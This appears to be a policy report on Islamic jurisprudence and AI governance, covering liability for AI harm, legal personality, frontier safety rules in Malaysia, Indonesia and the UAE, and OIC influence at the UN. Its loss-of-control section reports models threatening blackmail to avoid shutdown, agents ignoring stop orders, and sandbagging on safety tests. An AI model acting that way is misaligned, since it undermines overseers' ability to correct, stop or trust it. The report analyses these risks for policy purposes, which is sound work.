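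The Geneva experts agreed that people must keep control and judgement over the use of force and cannot transfer accountability to a machine. To reach consensus, they dropped requirements that weapons be reliable, predictable and traceable. The Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the parties extended the talks for two years without committing to binding rules. About 100 countries had wanted such rules, but Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

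### Is the demand for a human distinctively Islamic?

The demand for human control over decisions in courts, government and war is not distinctively Islamic. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics opposes leaving life-and-death decisions to machines, European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions, and Malaysia's proposed dignity principle cites no religious source. Pope Leo XIV has called for quick action on AI weapons. Even Russia told the Geneva meeting that human control was important, though it insisted that each state decide what form it takes.

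The Islamic grounds for human oversight are more distinctive. A jurist who requires the decision-maker to have taklif, or accountability before God, has no reason to drop that requirement as machines become more accurate, because they still cannot answer to God. People who want oversight because machines make mistakes, by contrast, should want less of it as machines improve. Some secular philosophers reach a position similar to the jurist's through human dignity, arguing that no one should be killed on the basis of a calculation, however good it is.

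Fatwa-giving is the clearest case in which Islamic and secular rules differ in content as well as in their grounds. Al-Nawawi requires a mufti to be a learned and trustworthy Muslim, whereas a secular regulator would accept any competent official. The Islamic grounds could also lead to stricter rules elsewhere. A judge who signed machine-written judgments without reading them would satisfy a law that required only a human signature, but he would have weighed none of the evidence for which he must answer to God. None of the state positions on courts, lawmaking or weapons described here derives such stricter rules from Islamic law.

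## Who answers for harm done by AI

Jurists who insist on a human judge or mufti want someone to answer for each decision. People injured by an AI system also want someone to compensate them. Islamic law treats guilt and compensation separately, so a person can owe compensation without having sinned.

### Why a machine has no duties

Taklif, or being bound by duties, requires understanding. According to a saying of the Prophet, the pen that records a person's deeds is lifted from the sleeper, the child and the insane. Most jurists reason that a machine is even less able to understand a command and choose to obey it. In *Kerangka Fiqh bagi Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Islam*, Ashaari, Subri and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 33 AI papers from the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's Doha session. All eight papers that dealt mainly with legal capacity concluded that AI cannot bear religious duties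 because it lacks full reason, free will and moral awareness.

The same reasoning rules out punishing a machine. In *Liability for Errors Resulting from Artificial Intelligence*, the Jordanian mufti Farhan (2025) describes research that treats a killer robot like a knife, so retaliation may fall on the person who controlled it but not on the robot.

This conclusion may not hold for every future machine. Ashaari and colleagues criticise most of the Doha papers for not separating narrow tools from systems with general, humanlike intelligence. They argue that even general systems would have no duties, because they would have no soul. Technical progress is irrelevant if duties require a soul. But if reason and will are enough, a being may not need to be human to have duties, since the Quran also holds jinn answerable to God.

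Compensation follows different rules. Jurists distinguish the capacity to own property and owe debts from the capacity to act. Sitiris and Busari (2024), in *The Legal Capacity (al-Ahliyyah) of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Jurisprudential Perspective*, explain that a newborn has the first in full and gains the second with maturity. A child who breaks a neighbour's window is therefore innocent but still owes for the damage. Under the Ottoman civil code, the child pays from his own property, or when he later acquires some, and his guardian owes nothing. An AI system owns nothing, so it could not pay even under these rules.

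### Direct and indirect causes

Daman is liability to make good a loss. Its best-known codification is the Majalla, which the Ottoman Empire began to enact in 1869. The Majalla codifies the law of the Hanafi school, although the Ottomans borrowed French models for much of their other law. Stanford Law School's *Civil Responsibility* (2018) calls it less a code than a digest of opinion, because most provisions settle specific cases. However, the Majalla opens with general maxims, including Articles 90 to 94, which set out who pays for a loss (*Ottoman Civil Code*, English translation by C. A. Hooper).

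| Article | Rule | Example from the code |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | If one person causes a loss indirectly and another does the damaging act, the second pays | One man digs a well in the public road and another makes an animal fall into it |
| 91 | An act that the law allows creates no claim to compensation | An animal falls into a well that a man dug on his own land |
| 92 | A person who does the damaging act pays, even without intending it | A man slips and falls on someone's goods |
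| 93 | A person who only causes the act pays only if he acted intentionally | A hunter's shot frightens an animal, which runs off and breaks its leg |
| 94 | Nobody is liable for damage that animals do "of their own accord" | An animal breaks loose and damages a neighbour's property |

On its own, Article 93 would excuse much carelessness. Article 924 narrows it by making people liable for harm they cause indirectly if their act was wrongful. For example, a man who digs a well in a public road without permission must pay for an animal that falls into it, even though he did not mean to hurt it.

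The rule on animals also has exceptions. Under Article 929, an owner pays if he knows that his animal is eating someone's crops and does nothing, or if neighbours have warned him that his bull gores and he still lets it roam. A rider on the public road pays for collisions and for blows from the forefeet, but not for kicks from the hind legs.

Jurists apply these rules to AI differently. In one of the Doha papers, Ahmad al-Haddad of the United Arab Emirates compared AI to a ridden animal, so the AI's owner or operator must pay for the harm it does. Farhan cites the maxim that harm by a beast creates no liability, but says it doesn't cover harm caused by a rider or driver. The ridden animal is the better comparison for most AI, because a company has put the system to work and profits from it, while the stray animal fits only a system that nobody operates any more.

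Farhan prefers to compare AI to the whale in a case that classical jurists considered, in which a man throws someone into deep water and a whale swallows the victim. The whale does the killing but has no duties, so the man is liable. On this view, the AI is the direct doer, and whoever exposed the victim to it is liable. Some of the Doha papers instead treated the AI as a mere technical cause and the human as the direct doer. The choice matters most to people who were careful, because a direct doer is liable regardless of fault, while an indirect cause is liable only if at fault.

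### The missed tumour

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool to read scans. In a trial on 100 tumours, doctors working alone found 85 and the tool found 92. The tool missed five that the doctors found, so the two together would have found 97. The hospital tells its doctors to spend only thirty seconds on any scan the tool marks as clear.

The tool marks one patient's scan as clear. Her doctor signs the report without opening the image, although a routine check would have revealed a tumour. By the time another hospital finds it, the cancer has spread.

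The Majalla's detailed rules concern property, while classical law compensates death and injury through blood money and related payments. Jurists distinguish between direct and indirect causes in both areas.

The doctor's signature on the report is the closest thing to a direct act. If a court treats it as one, Article 90 makes him liable for the whole loss. That reading is awkward, because he destroyed nothing and only failed to stop a disease. Jurists also generally excuse a competent doctor who treats a patient with consent and proper care. One Doha paper likewise held doctors and hospitals liable for medical AI only if they were negligent. This doctor is liable on either view because he skipped the check.

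**The hospital.** Article 89 holds the person who performs an act responsible, rather than the person who ordered it, unless there was compulsion. The thirty-second rule alone would therefore not make the hospital pay for the doctor's act. Much like the owner of the goring bull, the hospital could still be liable as a wrongful indirect cause if managers kept the rule after staff had reported missed tumours. A jurist could also cite Article 87, under which whoever enjoys a thing must accept its disadvantages, because the hospital saved money on doctors' time.

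Shawki Allam, Egypt's former Grand Mufti, argued in Doha that manufacturers should pay for defects and users for negligence. But missing one tumour does not clearly make a tool defective if it finds 92 in 100, and this developer published its error rate. The doctor also signed off before the loss occurred, which makes the developer's responsibility less direct. Jurists recognise contract terms as a separate ground of liability, so the hospital could recover money from the developer if their contract provided for it.

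A court applying an ordinary negligence standard would ask whether each party owed the patient reasonable care, failed to provide it and so caused her loss. The doctor clearly meets that test. The hospital would normally pay for its employee's negligence, and the thirty-second rule might itself be negligent. The developer would owe a share if better testing or a clearer warning would have prevented the mistake. The court might put half the loss on the doctor, 35% on the hospital and 15% on the developer. The hospital would then pay 85%, because it would cover the doctor's share as well as its own.

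Small changes to the facts show where the two approaches diverge.

| What happened | Who pays under the Majalla's rules | Who pays for negligence |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor signed without looking | The doctor | The hospital, for itself and the doctor, and perhaps the developer |
| Doctors never saw scans that the tool cleared, and managers ignored reports of missed tumours | The hospital | The hospital |
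| Doctors never saw such scans, and the developer had hidden a known defect | The developer | The developer |
| Doctors never saw such scans, and everybody took reasonable care | Nobody, unless the hospital counts as the direct doer | Nobody |

In the first case, the Majalla's rules are worse for the patient if the doctor cannot pay. They are also easier on a careless developer, because only the doctor's mistake leads to liability.

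In the last and hardest case, the patient is one of the five whose tumours only a doctor would have found, but the hospital chose the tool because it finds twelve that doctors miss. Her best argument in negligence is that the hospital should have used both the tool and a doctor. If the court finds that too expensive to expect, her negligence claim fails. Under Article 92 she could still recover the full amount if the court treated the hospital as having acted directly through its tool.

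It may also become harder to prove what a doctor would have found. Farhan cites a Polish study in which experienced doctors' detection rate in bowel examinations fell by about six percentage points after three months of using AI. If the same happened here, the doctor could honestly say that he would now have missed the tumour too. The patient would then have to argue that the hospital was wrong to let its doctors' skills decline.

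### What survives in modern civil codes

Islamic rules on liability can apply to AI through ordinary civil law, without an AI statute. Jordan's Civil Code keeps the distinction between direct and indirect harm. A person who causes harm directly must pay without any further condition, and even someone who lacks discernment owes compensation. Farhan concludes that the operator or programmer must therefore pay for harm caused by an autonomous system. The code is stronger evidence of Islamic influence than most AI guidelines, because its distinction comes from fiqh, differs from a general negligence standard and binds the courts.

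*Liability for Artificial Intelligence Damages in Islamic Jurisprudence and Iraqi Law* (2025) finds that fiqh can hold the humans in control liable, while Iraqi law relies on general principles and needs specific legislation. *Civil Liability for Damages Caused by Autonomous Decisions of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a study from a Saudi university, argues that fault-based rules fail when nobody made a clear mistake. It argues for using Article 132 of the Saudi Civil Transactions Law instead, which, like a similar rule in France, makes the custodian of a thing liable for the harm it does.

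That would help the patient in the hardest case, but she would have to show who the custodian was. The hospital uses the tool every day, while the developer may be able to change it overnight with an update. The Saudi study proposes joint liability for the parties involved and a presumption that the system caused the harm, which they could rebut. The presumption would reverse Article 8 of the Majalla, which treats a person as free from liability until someone proves otherwise. A good reason to reverse it is that the hospital and developer hold the records the patient would need.

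### Could an AI system be a legal person?

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy recommended a study of legal personality, but no published outcome has turned up. The academy's council began its next session in Putrajaya, Malaysia, on 1 December 2026, according to the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah. Committees were still drafting resolutions two days later, the Egyptian newspaper Youm7 reported.

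Most of the Doha papers on capacity opposed the idea that AI could have it. Akram Laldin, a Malaysian scholar, was more open. His paper set out three possibilities: AI has no capacity, it has a limited capacity to own and owe, or it might in some contexts gain a capacity to act. He kept moral responsibility with people in every case.

Supporters of legal personhood for AI can point to the waqf, an endowment permanently dedicated to a religious or charitable purpose. A waqf has no mind, but its manager can collect rent and pay debts on its behalf. Abideen and Ghani, in *The Concept of Legal Personality*, consider whether such institutions allow Islamic law to accept legal persons, including AI. Companies are a closer parallel. A company cannot pray, as Malaysia's Federal Court observed, but it can still owe money. If an AI system had its own fund, the patient could sue that system alone, without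 having to trace the error through a chain of suppliers.

Some researchers want AI systems to have a limited form of legal personality. Sitiris and Busari would treat an AI system as an artificial person for some purposes, with its owner or operator paying for the harm it does. Researchers at Islamic Azad University in Yasuj, Iran (2026), likewise propose a "limited legal personality" with set liabilities for the producer, operator and supervisor. *Towards Granting of Legal Personality to Autonomous Robots in the UAE* (2023) asks whether Dubai guidelines that make AI systems "subject to legal accountability" are a first step towards legal personality. That phrase could equally refer to the people behind the systems.

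Opponents reply that people make the decisions for a company or a waqf. Ashaari and colleagues see no such human representation in an AI system, which they regard as a tool. Another objection is that the academy accepted limited liability for companies in 1992 because people who deal with such a company know about the limit, whereas the hospital's patient may not even know that software read her scan. European Union law also classes AI systems as products rather than persons, according to Pizzetti (2025).

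The case for giving the machine legal personality is weak. If the owner pays, as Sitiris and Busari propose, the patient gains nothing from suing the machine. Otherwise, she can recover only what the law made the owner put into the machine's fund. Compulsory insurance would provide the same money without making the machine a legal person. The academy has rejected commercial insurance but allows cooperative insurance, in which members contribute to a shared fund, so the compulsory insurance could be cooperative.

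Sitiris and Busari's idea of using interdiction, a legal restriction on what someone may do, is more useful. Hanafi jurists allowed the authorities to stop an ignorant physician from practising, and the Majalla justifies this by the need to prevent public harm. A regulator could withdraw a dangerous diagnostic tool for the same reason, whether or not the tool was a legal person.

### Sophia's citizenship

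In October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanlike robot made by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. The announcement drew publicity, and complaints that a robot had received rights before Saudi women and foreign workers.

Sophia's Saudi citizenship had little or no known legal effect. No known decree defines the robot's rights or duties, and nothing suggests that Sophia could own property, sign a contract or stand trial. If the robot had injured a visitor, the visitor would still have had to seek compensation from its owner or operator.

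Liability depends on legal personality, not citizenship. A tourist in Riyadh, for example, can sue and be sued without being a citizen. Sitiris and Busari, who take the grant of citizenship seriously, still conclude that robots lack the traits for full legal capacity.

### Identifiable people, and people nobody can find

Current drafts give the same basic answer as the jurists. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament in June 2026 that AI has no legal personality or moral responsibility, so the people and organisations that build, supply, operate or use it must answer for it, according to Astro Awani's *Manusia, organisasi bertanggungjawab urus risiko sistem AI* (2026). Secular governments say the same, so this agreement is not evidence of Islamic influence.

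The draft rule and classical liability serve different purposes. Malaysia's accountability principle requires identifiable people to be responsible for a system from the start, while daman determines who pays after a loss. The hospital could satisfy the principle by naming its head of radiology, who might have neither the money to compensate a patient nor the power to change the tool. Classical law provides compensation but sometimes leaves the loss with the victim, as when an animal falls into a well on private land. A rule that someone must always be responsible does not allow for that result. The idea of trusteeship does not allow for it either, since a developer who owes no money may still have to answer to God.

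Both approaches struggle with open-weight models, because strangers can alter them. Suppose a developer publishes a free scan-reading model that rejects blurred images. An anonymous user removes this safeguard and reposts the model under another name. A small clinic downloads the altered model, which then reports that a blurred scan shows no disease.

The anonymous user did wrong and would count as a developer under Malaysia's proposal, but the patient cannot sue someone nobody can find. She can sue the clinic, which relied on a medical tool of unknown origin and would probably be liable under either the Majalla or a negligence standard.

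If she had run the model on her own computer, only the original developer would be left to answer for the harm. The developer could compare publication to digging a well on private land, a lawful act that creates no liability. Her lawyer could reply that the internet is more like the public road, where strangers are bound to pass. The lawyer's comparison is better if the developer knew how easily users could remove the safeguard. Gobind acknowledged that a safe system can become risky once someone modifies it. Unlike the owner of a dangerous bull, who can tie it up after a warning, a developer cannot recall copies that strangers have downloaded. Any duty would therefore have to apply before release, such as a duty to test how easily the safeguard can be removed.

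If the developer tested the system and took reasonable care, there may be nobody left who has to pay compensation. Classical Islamic law faced a similar problem with unsolved killings. When a Muslim was found dead at Khaybar and his relatives could not prove who had killed him, the Prophet paid the blood money himself. Hanafi jurists later ruled that if a body was found in a neighbourhood and the killer was unknown, the residents had to pay. If the body lay in a main road, the public treasury paid.

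These rules suggest two ways to finance the compensation fund that the Saudi study proposes. Companies that release open-weight models could pay into it, as the neighbourhood's residents do, or the state could pay, as the treasury does. A levy on companies would be fairer to taxpayers, but careful developers would pay for the failures of reckless ones unless the amount depended on how well each company had tested its models.

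## Loss of control and other frontier risks

Rules on frontier risk have to work before harm occurs. A compensation fund can pay a patient whose tumour a faulty model missed, but it would do little good after a disaster that killed millions of people. Ministers in Malaysia and Indonesia warned in 2026 about AI systems that act without people's approval or against their instructions, and an Abu Dhabi company has promised to pause work on a model if the company can't secure it. But no AI law in force in Malaysia, Indonesia or the UAE is known to require private developers to test for such dangers.

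Loss of control can begin with a small fault. A company might tell an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to stop a job, and the agent might finish anyway because its training rewarded finishing. This is a nuisance if the agent only renames photographs, but if it can copy itself to other computers, the same fault could leave nobody able to switch it off.

### Warnings from Malaysia and Indonesia

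Astro Awani reported that Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament on 28 October 2026 that the government knew autonomous AI might act against human instructions and avoid being shut down, as the American developer Anthropic had reported. He presented the planned AI Governance Bill as a suitable response and argued that the country needed stronger AI safety to protect its sovereignty.

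Gobind did not name the report he had in mind. In tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several developers handled email for a fictional company. When they learned that an executive planned to shut them down, many threatened to reveal his affair. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so the tests show that models can behave this way but not how often they would in ordinary work.

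The bill may not address this danger well. According to The Star, Gobind promised in early October that high-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight. But under the July proposal, a system's risk tier depends on a list of harms, such as death and injury, that does not include resisting shutdown. An agent that ignored a stop command while sorting photographs could therefore count as low-risk, even if its developer planned to sell the same model to a power company. The proposed duty to report near misses could help if the regulator counts an ignored stop command as a near miss even when it causes no damage.

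Indonesian officials have focused on AI agents that make mistakes. The deputy communications minister, Nezar Patria, told a conference in August that once an agent acts, "a mistake is no longer a typo you can edit" (Kurniawan, 2026, *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems*). If a chatbot drafts a bank transfer with an extra zero, the customer can correct it, but an agent may already have sent the money.

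Nezar said the planned presidential regulation would require meaningful human oversight of AI systems that affect the public. Developers of high-risk systems would have to assess risks from the design stage, and algorithms would have to be explainable and auditable. These requirements suit errors like the mistaken transfer. They would be less reliable against a system that hid its actions, because the overseer would see only what the system showed.

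President Prabowo Subianto came closer to the problem of control in November, when he told the ASEAN-Japan summit in Manila that people must have "real and effective" control of AI, according to Putra. That is a higher standard than a clerk's signature, but the speech created no duties, and Prabowo had not signed the AI regulations that could have given that standard legal force.

### What Malaysia's safety institute could find

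Malaysia's government has launched an AI Safety Institute, MY-AISafe, but Gobind told parliament on 24 November that the government was still developing it. According to GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute*, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim launched the institute's parent body, a permanent state corporation called AI Malaysia, and the institute will give regulators and organisations technical help with AI risks. Xinhua reported that it will research and test for safety risks and write evaluation methods and standards. An AI ethics code and a standards platform are meant to support the same work.

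The institute's role is reportedly advisory. The Central AI Authority in the planned bill would presumably have the power to order changes to a model. The institute could download open-weight models and test them thoroughly, but for closed American models it would need the developer's cooperation. Otherwise it would have to test them as an ordinary customer, without seeing how the developer trained them.

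A basic shutdown test would give an agent a long task, order it to stop halfway through and record whether it did. Such tests find common faults much more easily than rare ones. Suppose an agent ignores the order once in 100,000 runs. If the institute tested it 1,000 times, there would be a 99% chance of seeing no failures. Companies that ran the agent a million times a day would see about ten failures daily. A model might also conceal a dangerous ability during tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

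Passing the tests would therefore be weak evidence that a very capable model was safe, while failing them would be a good reason to stop its release. Malaysia could pool test results with its neighbours through the ASEAN AI Safety Network. Southeast Asian leaders agreed to set up the network in October 2025, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025).

### Promises from Abu Dhabi

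Two Abu Dhabi developers signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). One is G42, the state-backed company building the emirate's large computing cluster. The other is the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body that makes the Falcon language models, many of which anyone can download.

The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks setting out when a model's risks would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below that point, according to the law firm Freshfields. They were to publish their thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025.

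G42 (2025) announced its framework on 6 February, a few days before the summit. The Technology Innovation Institute missed the deadline and was still among the signatories without a framework in December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The institute may have published one since. Its delay matters because it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

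METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the two danger thresholds that G42's framework starts with. The first covers models that could help someone with only introductory experience of biology to develop a biological weapon, or help to design new ones that would do far more damage. The second covers models that could enable cyberattacks. As a model becomes more dangerous, G42 must apply higher levels of two kinds of safeguards. One kind limits what users can get from the model, and the other protects its weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft.

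| Level | Protection against misuse | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards, for models with minimal dangerous abilities | None needed, because the model poses no significant security risk; open release is possible |
| 2 | Even a determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Access controls and simulated attacks |
| 3 | The model withstands sophisticated attempts at misuse | Encryption, and access that needs several people's approval |
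| 4 | The model withstands concerted attempts with a state's support | "Maximum" security |

G42 has promised to restrict the deployment of any model it cannot protect well enough against misuse, and to pause further development of a model's abilities if it cannot protect the model well enough against theft. The second promise is more demanding because it applies even to models that G42 never releases.

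Neither of G42's thresholds covers loss of control, the danger that worried the Malaysian minister. A G42 agent that resisted being switched off but could not help with weapons or hacking would not cross either one. G42 lists autonomous operation only as a "potential future" addition. According to METR's comparison, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and the Korean company Naver had each included autonomy, misalignment or loss of control in their policies by December 2025.

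*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 scored 24%, above the median of 18% but below Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%). It did best on governance, because it has a dedicated board for frontier AI and promises both internal and external audits. Its risk thresholds were imprecise, and it did not justify its assumption that its tests would match the efforts of real attackers.

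The researchers work at SaferAI and disclose that it helped G42 write the framework. That help may partly explain the relatively high score, since a company advised by SaferAI would naturally include what SaferAI looks for. The study also scores written promises and does not measure whether a company keeps them. It notes that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation details it had promised.

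There is little public evidence that G42 has kept its promises. The company promised to publish annual transparency reports, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* includes an entry on the framework, so it has reported on its AI policies at least once. Stronger evidence would be an outside auditor's finding that G42 ran its biological and cyber tests and acted on the results.

G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university released the reasoning model K2 Think in September 2025 for anyone to download. Under the framework, open release is appropriate only for models that pose no significant security risk. K2 Think may well meet that standard, since it was much smaller than the leading American models. But outsiders can't check this without the test results, and Stelling and colleagues found that the framework includes no commitment to share them.

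The problem extends beyond the Gulf. *Second key update*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarises findings from the *International AI Safety Report* that companies' commitments are hard to verify from outside. Stelling and colleagues found measures against loss of control badly underdeveloped across the industry. But California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, while the UAE's AI charter has no penalties. US chip export conditions do bind G42, but they cover security and diversion and are not known to require tests for loss of control.

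G42's own models may never become dangerous enough to trigger a pause. Its data centres could matter more, because American companies will be able to train or run far more capable models there. G42's framework describes safeguards for its own models, so the safeguards on a customer's model would depend mainly on the customer's policy. The UAE could close this gap by requiring every company that trains a frontier model on its territory to publish a framework and admit auditors.

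### How jurists could judge a small chance of catastrophe

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's ruling on AI does not mention catastrophic harm. In their review of the papers behind the ruling, Ashaari and colleagues consider AI with general, humanlike intelligence, but they ask whether it would have religious duties, not whether people could control it. It is unclear how much other Muslim scholars have written about human extinction or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person).

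In January 2023 Sheikh Abdallah Bin Bayyah signed the Vatican-backed Rome Call for AI Ethics, which asks for transparent and reliable AI but not for a halt to its development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Neither this report nor the academy's ruling establishes whether any leading Muslim jurist has signed that statement.

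Jurists can still draw on existing doctrines for a good deal of guidance. Suppose a developer wants to train a model that would probably speed up the search for cancer treatments. Its engineers think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model will escape human control and kill everyone. With a world population of eight billion, that is an average of eight million deaths. Waiting a year for better safeguards would delay treatments that could have saved a million people. Waiting would then save lives on average if it removed more than an eighth of the risk.

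The protection of life does not settle this case by itself, since cancer patients' lives count too. But extinction, unlike other disasters, would destroy everything that the five aims of Islamic law protect. No one would remain to worship, raise children or own property. A jurist could also cite the Quran's warning against throwing oneself into destruction (2:195), though the developer would be exposing everyone else as well.

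The no-harm maxim raises the question of whether exposing people to a risk already harms them. Classical law sometimes intervened before any damage occurred. Under the Majalla, the owner of a leaning wall was liable for the damage when it fell if somebody had warned him to pull it down and he had had time to do so. AI developers have also had warnings, some from their own tests. But liability can't deter developers from risking a disaster that would leave nobody alive to claim compensation, so a jurist would need to turn the warning into a duty to stop.

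Blocking the means is the most natural doctrine for forbidding the project in advance, but its classical form depends heavily on how likely the harm is. The thirteenth-century jurist al-Qarafi reported agreement that people may not dig wells in public roads or put poison in food, but that they may plant vines even though someone might make wine from the grapes. A one in 1,000 chance of disaster seems closer to the permitted case of planting vines.

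The comparison fails because the harms differ so much in size. If a few grapes become wine, the damage is limited and other people can respond to it, which would be impossible after extinction. A jurist who let severity offset low probability could forbid the training run without forbidding vineyards, but he would have to defend extending al-Qarafi's examples in this way.

A pause in AI development would fail al-Ghazali's strict test for public benefit because the test requires certainty. Preventing extinction would protect all five aims of Islamic law and benefit everyone, but neither the danger nor the success of a pause is certain.

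### Permission, remote dangers and providence

A developer could argue that new things are permissible until someone produces evidence against them, and that an engineer's guess is not evidence. This defence works against a critic who offers only a frightening story. It weakens once tests show a model failing to stop when instructed, because the academy's rule on presumptions requires jurists to search thoroughly for contrary evidence. A developer who declined to run such tests could not fairly rely on the lack of results.

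The objection that the risk is too remote is harder to answer. Under Article 74 of the Majalla, mere supposition carries no weight, and jurists usually act on what is more likely than not. Many required Muslims who could reach Mecca only by sea to make the pilgrimage, as long as ships usually arrived safely. If every imaginable disaster justified a ban, jurists would have to ban most medical research. They might also have to reject a ban on AI, since giving up AI might leave humanity less able to stop the next pandemic.

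The pilgrims, however, accepted the danger for themselves to fulfil a religious duty, whereas the developer would impose it on billions of people who had not agreed. A low probability supported by evidence also differs from a supposition. A jurist could require the critic to describe how control might fail and to show that some part of the process occurs in tests. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards worked. This would exclude most invented disasters, but it could not produce a reliable figure for the risk.

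Some believers may feel that God would not let a machine end humanity. The Quran teaches that only God knows when the Hour, the end of the world, will come (7:187), and many Muslims expect certain signs to appear first. In one hadith, God promised the Prophet not to destroy his community through famine or drowning, but did not promise to keep Muslims from fighting one another. The hadith therefore offers little reassurance about people misusing AI as a weapon. Even if some people were guaranteed to survive, billions could still die.

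Islamic tradition also treats precaution as compatible with trust in God. When a man asked whether he should tie up his camel or trust God, the Prophet told him to do both. The caliph Umar turned back from Syria after hearing of a plague there. When he was asked whether he was fleeing God's decree, he replied that he was fleeing from God's decree to God's decree. According to the report, he decided to turn back because of the serious danger, without waiting for a religious text that covered it, and a companion told him only afterward that the Prophet had forbidden people to enter a land with plague.

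These arguments support a conditional pause better than a permanent ban. A council of jurists could adopt something like G42's rule, add loss of control to the thresholds and require an independent auditor to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. It would still have to advise a government whose rivals continued to develop frontier AI. Jurists generally allow a lesser harm to avoid a greater one, and officials in Abu Dhabi could argue that if the UAE stopped alone, the work would only move to a less careful country. That argument is weaker if several countries agree to stop together.

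## Influence on international coordination

A state influences international coordination on AI if it changes what other states agree to or do. In negotiations over a joint pause in work on dangerous AI systems, for example, a state would have influence if its delegate got a clause on independent audits added and other governments then set up audit bodies. Making a speech and signing a text that others drafted would not be enough.

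Muslim-majority states could gain influence through their votes, money, computing power, seats on the bodies that write reports and treaties, or the moral authority of their scholars.

### Votes at the United Nations

Palestine is the only one of the OIC's 57 member states that cannot vote in the UN General Assembly. The other 56 hold 29% of the Assembly's 193 votes. They can't pass a resolution alone. If every country votes, they also fall short of the 65 votes needed to block one that requires a two-thirds majority.

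OIC states can still win votes when they organise. In March 2024 Pakistan introduced a resolution on Islamophobia for the OIC, which the UN General Assembly passed by 115 votes to none with 44 abstentions. The UN Secretary-General later appointed the special envoy that the resolution had requested. We found no comparable OIC resolution on AI.

Most OIC states vote with the majority of countries on AI. In December 2025, 167 countries supported a resolution on military AI and 26 did not. Even if all 26 belonged to the OIC, at least 30 of its 56 voters must have supported the resolution. Because support was so broad, the vote is weak evidence of whether Muslim states coordinate.

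A resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, divided countries more. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favor, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons. No OIC member voted against the resolution, not even Pakistan, the only member with a nuclear arsenal. OIC states were all unwilling to oppose the text, but they may have split between supporting it and abstaining.

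The United States called a new UN scientific panel on AI an overreach of the UN's mandate, and in February 2026 it forced a vote on appointing the panel's 40 experts. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Tunisia, a member of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), abstained, as did Ukraine. Another 72 countries did not vote, and the total does not show how many were OIC members.

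Uruguay gave a speech for the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries, and Cyprus gave one for the European Union, but the UN's summary records none on behalf of the OIC. Iran's delegate spoke only for Iran and said that the "voice of developing countries must be heard", without mentioning Muslims.

### Seats on expert panels

Judging by the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, nine of the panel's 40 members are nationals of OIC states, one each from Burkina Faso, Egypt, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan, Senegal, Turkey, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. If seats were proportional to votes, OIC states would have about twelve. Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Malaysia, three of the most active Muslim-majority states in AI policy, have none.

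The UN chose the panel from more than 2,600 candidates, and its members serve in a personal capacity, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. These nine members therefore do not represent the OIC or their governments. Five of the nine are professors at universities in Europe or North America. None of their biographies mentions Islamic law or ethics.

The panel summarises research in an annual report and does not write rules. A member from Nigeria or Egypt could still affect the report by pointing out evidence that others would miss, such as how often safety filters fail in Hausa or Arabic. A fiqh argument about who may issue a ruling would be much less relevant to the report.

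Governments have a more direct link to the *International AI Safety Report*, a separate assessment of advanced AI, because they nominated members of its advisory panel. The UK government lists an adviser from SDAIA and a Turkish official responsible for foreign relations among the panel's members. These nominees could comment on drafts, but the independent experts who wrote the report made the final decisions about its content.

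### What survived into a UN text

The panel's legal basis is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Spain and Costa Rica, neither of which belongs to the OIC, led the talks on the resolution. It builds on the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024.

Two months earlier, the OIC's human rights commission had told member states in its Jeddah Declaration what to seek in the Compact talks and in AI policy more widely. Comparing the declaration with the final Compact is therefore a fair test of influence.

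The commission wanted a global fund for AI research. The Compact asks the Secretary-General to develop voluntary ways of paying for AI training and capacity in poorer countries, but it credits the idea of a global fund to the UN's own advisory body on AI rather than to the OIC. An Emirati minister and a member of Saudi Arabia's Shura Council sat on that body. They may have argued for the fund, but the body published its recommendations collectively, so the text doesn't show whether they did.

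The commission also urged OIC states to oppose language on sexual orientation and gender identity. The Compact contains no such language, but this does not show that the commission caused the omission. OIC diplomats may have helped to keep it out, as may Russia, the Vatican and many African governments, and UN texts that need consensus usually omit such language.

Iran joined Russia and a few other states in proposing an amendment against UN interference in states' domestic affairs to the wider agreement to which the Compact is attached. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African countries, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7. Many of those African countries belong to the OIC, so they sided with their region against a fellow OIC member.

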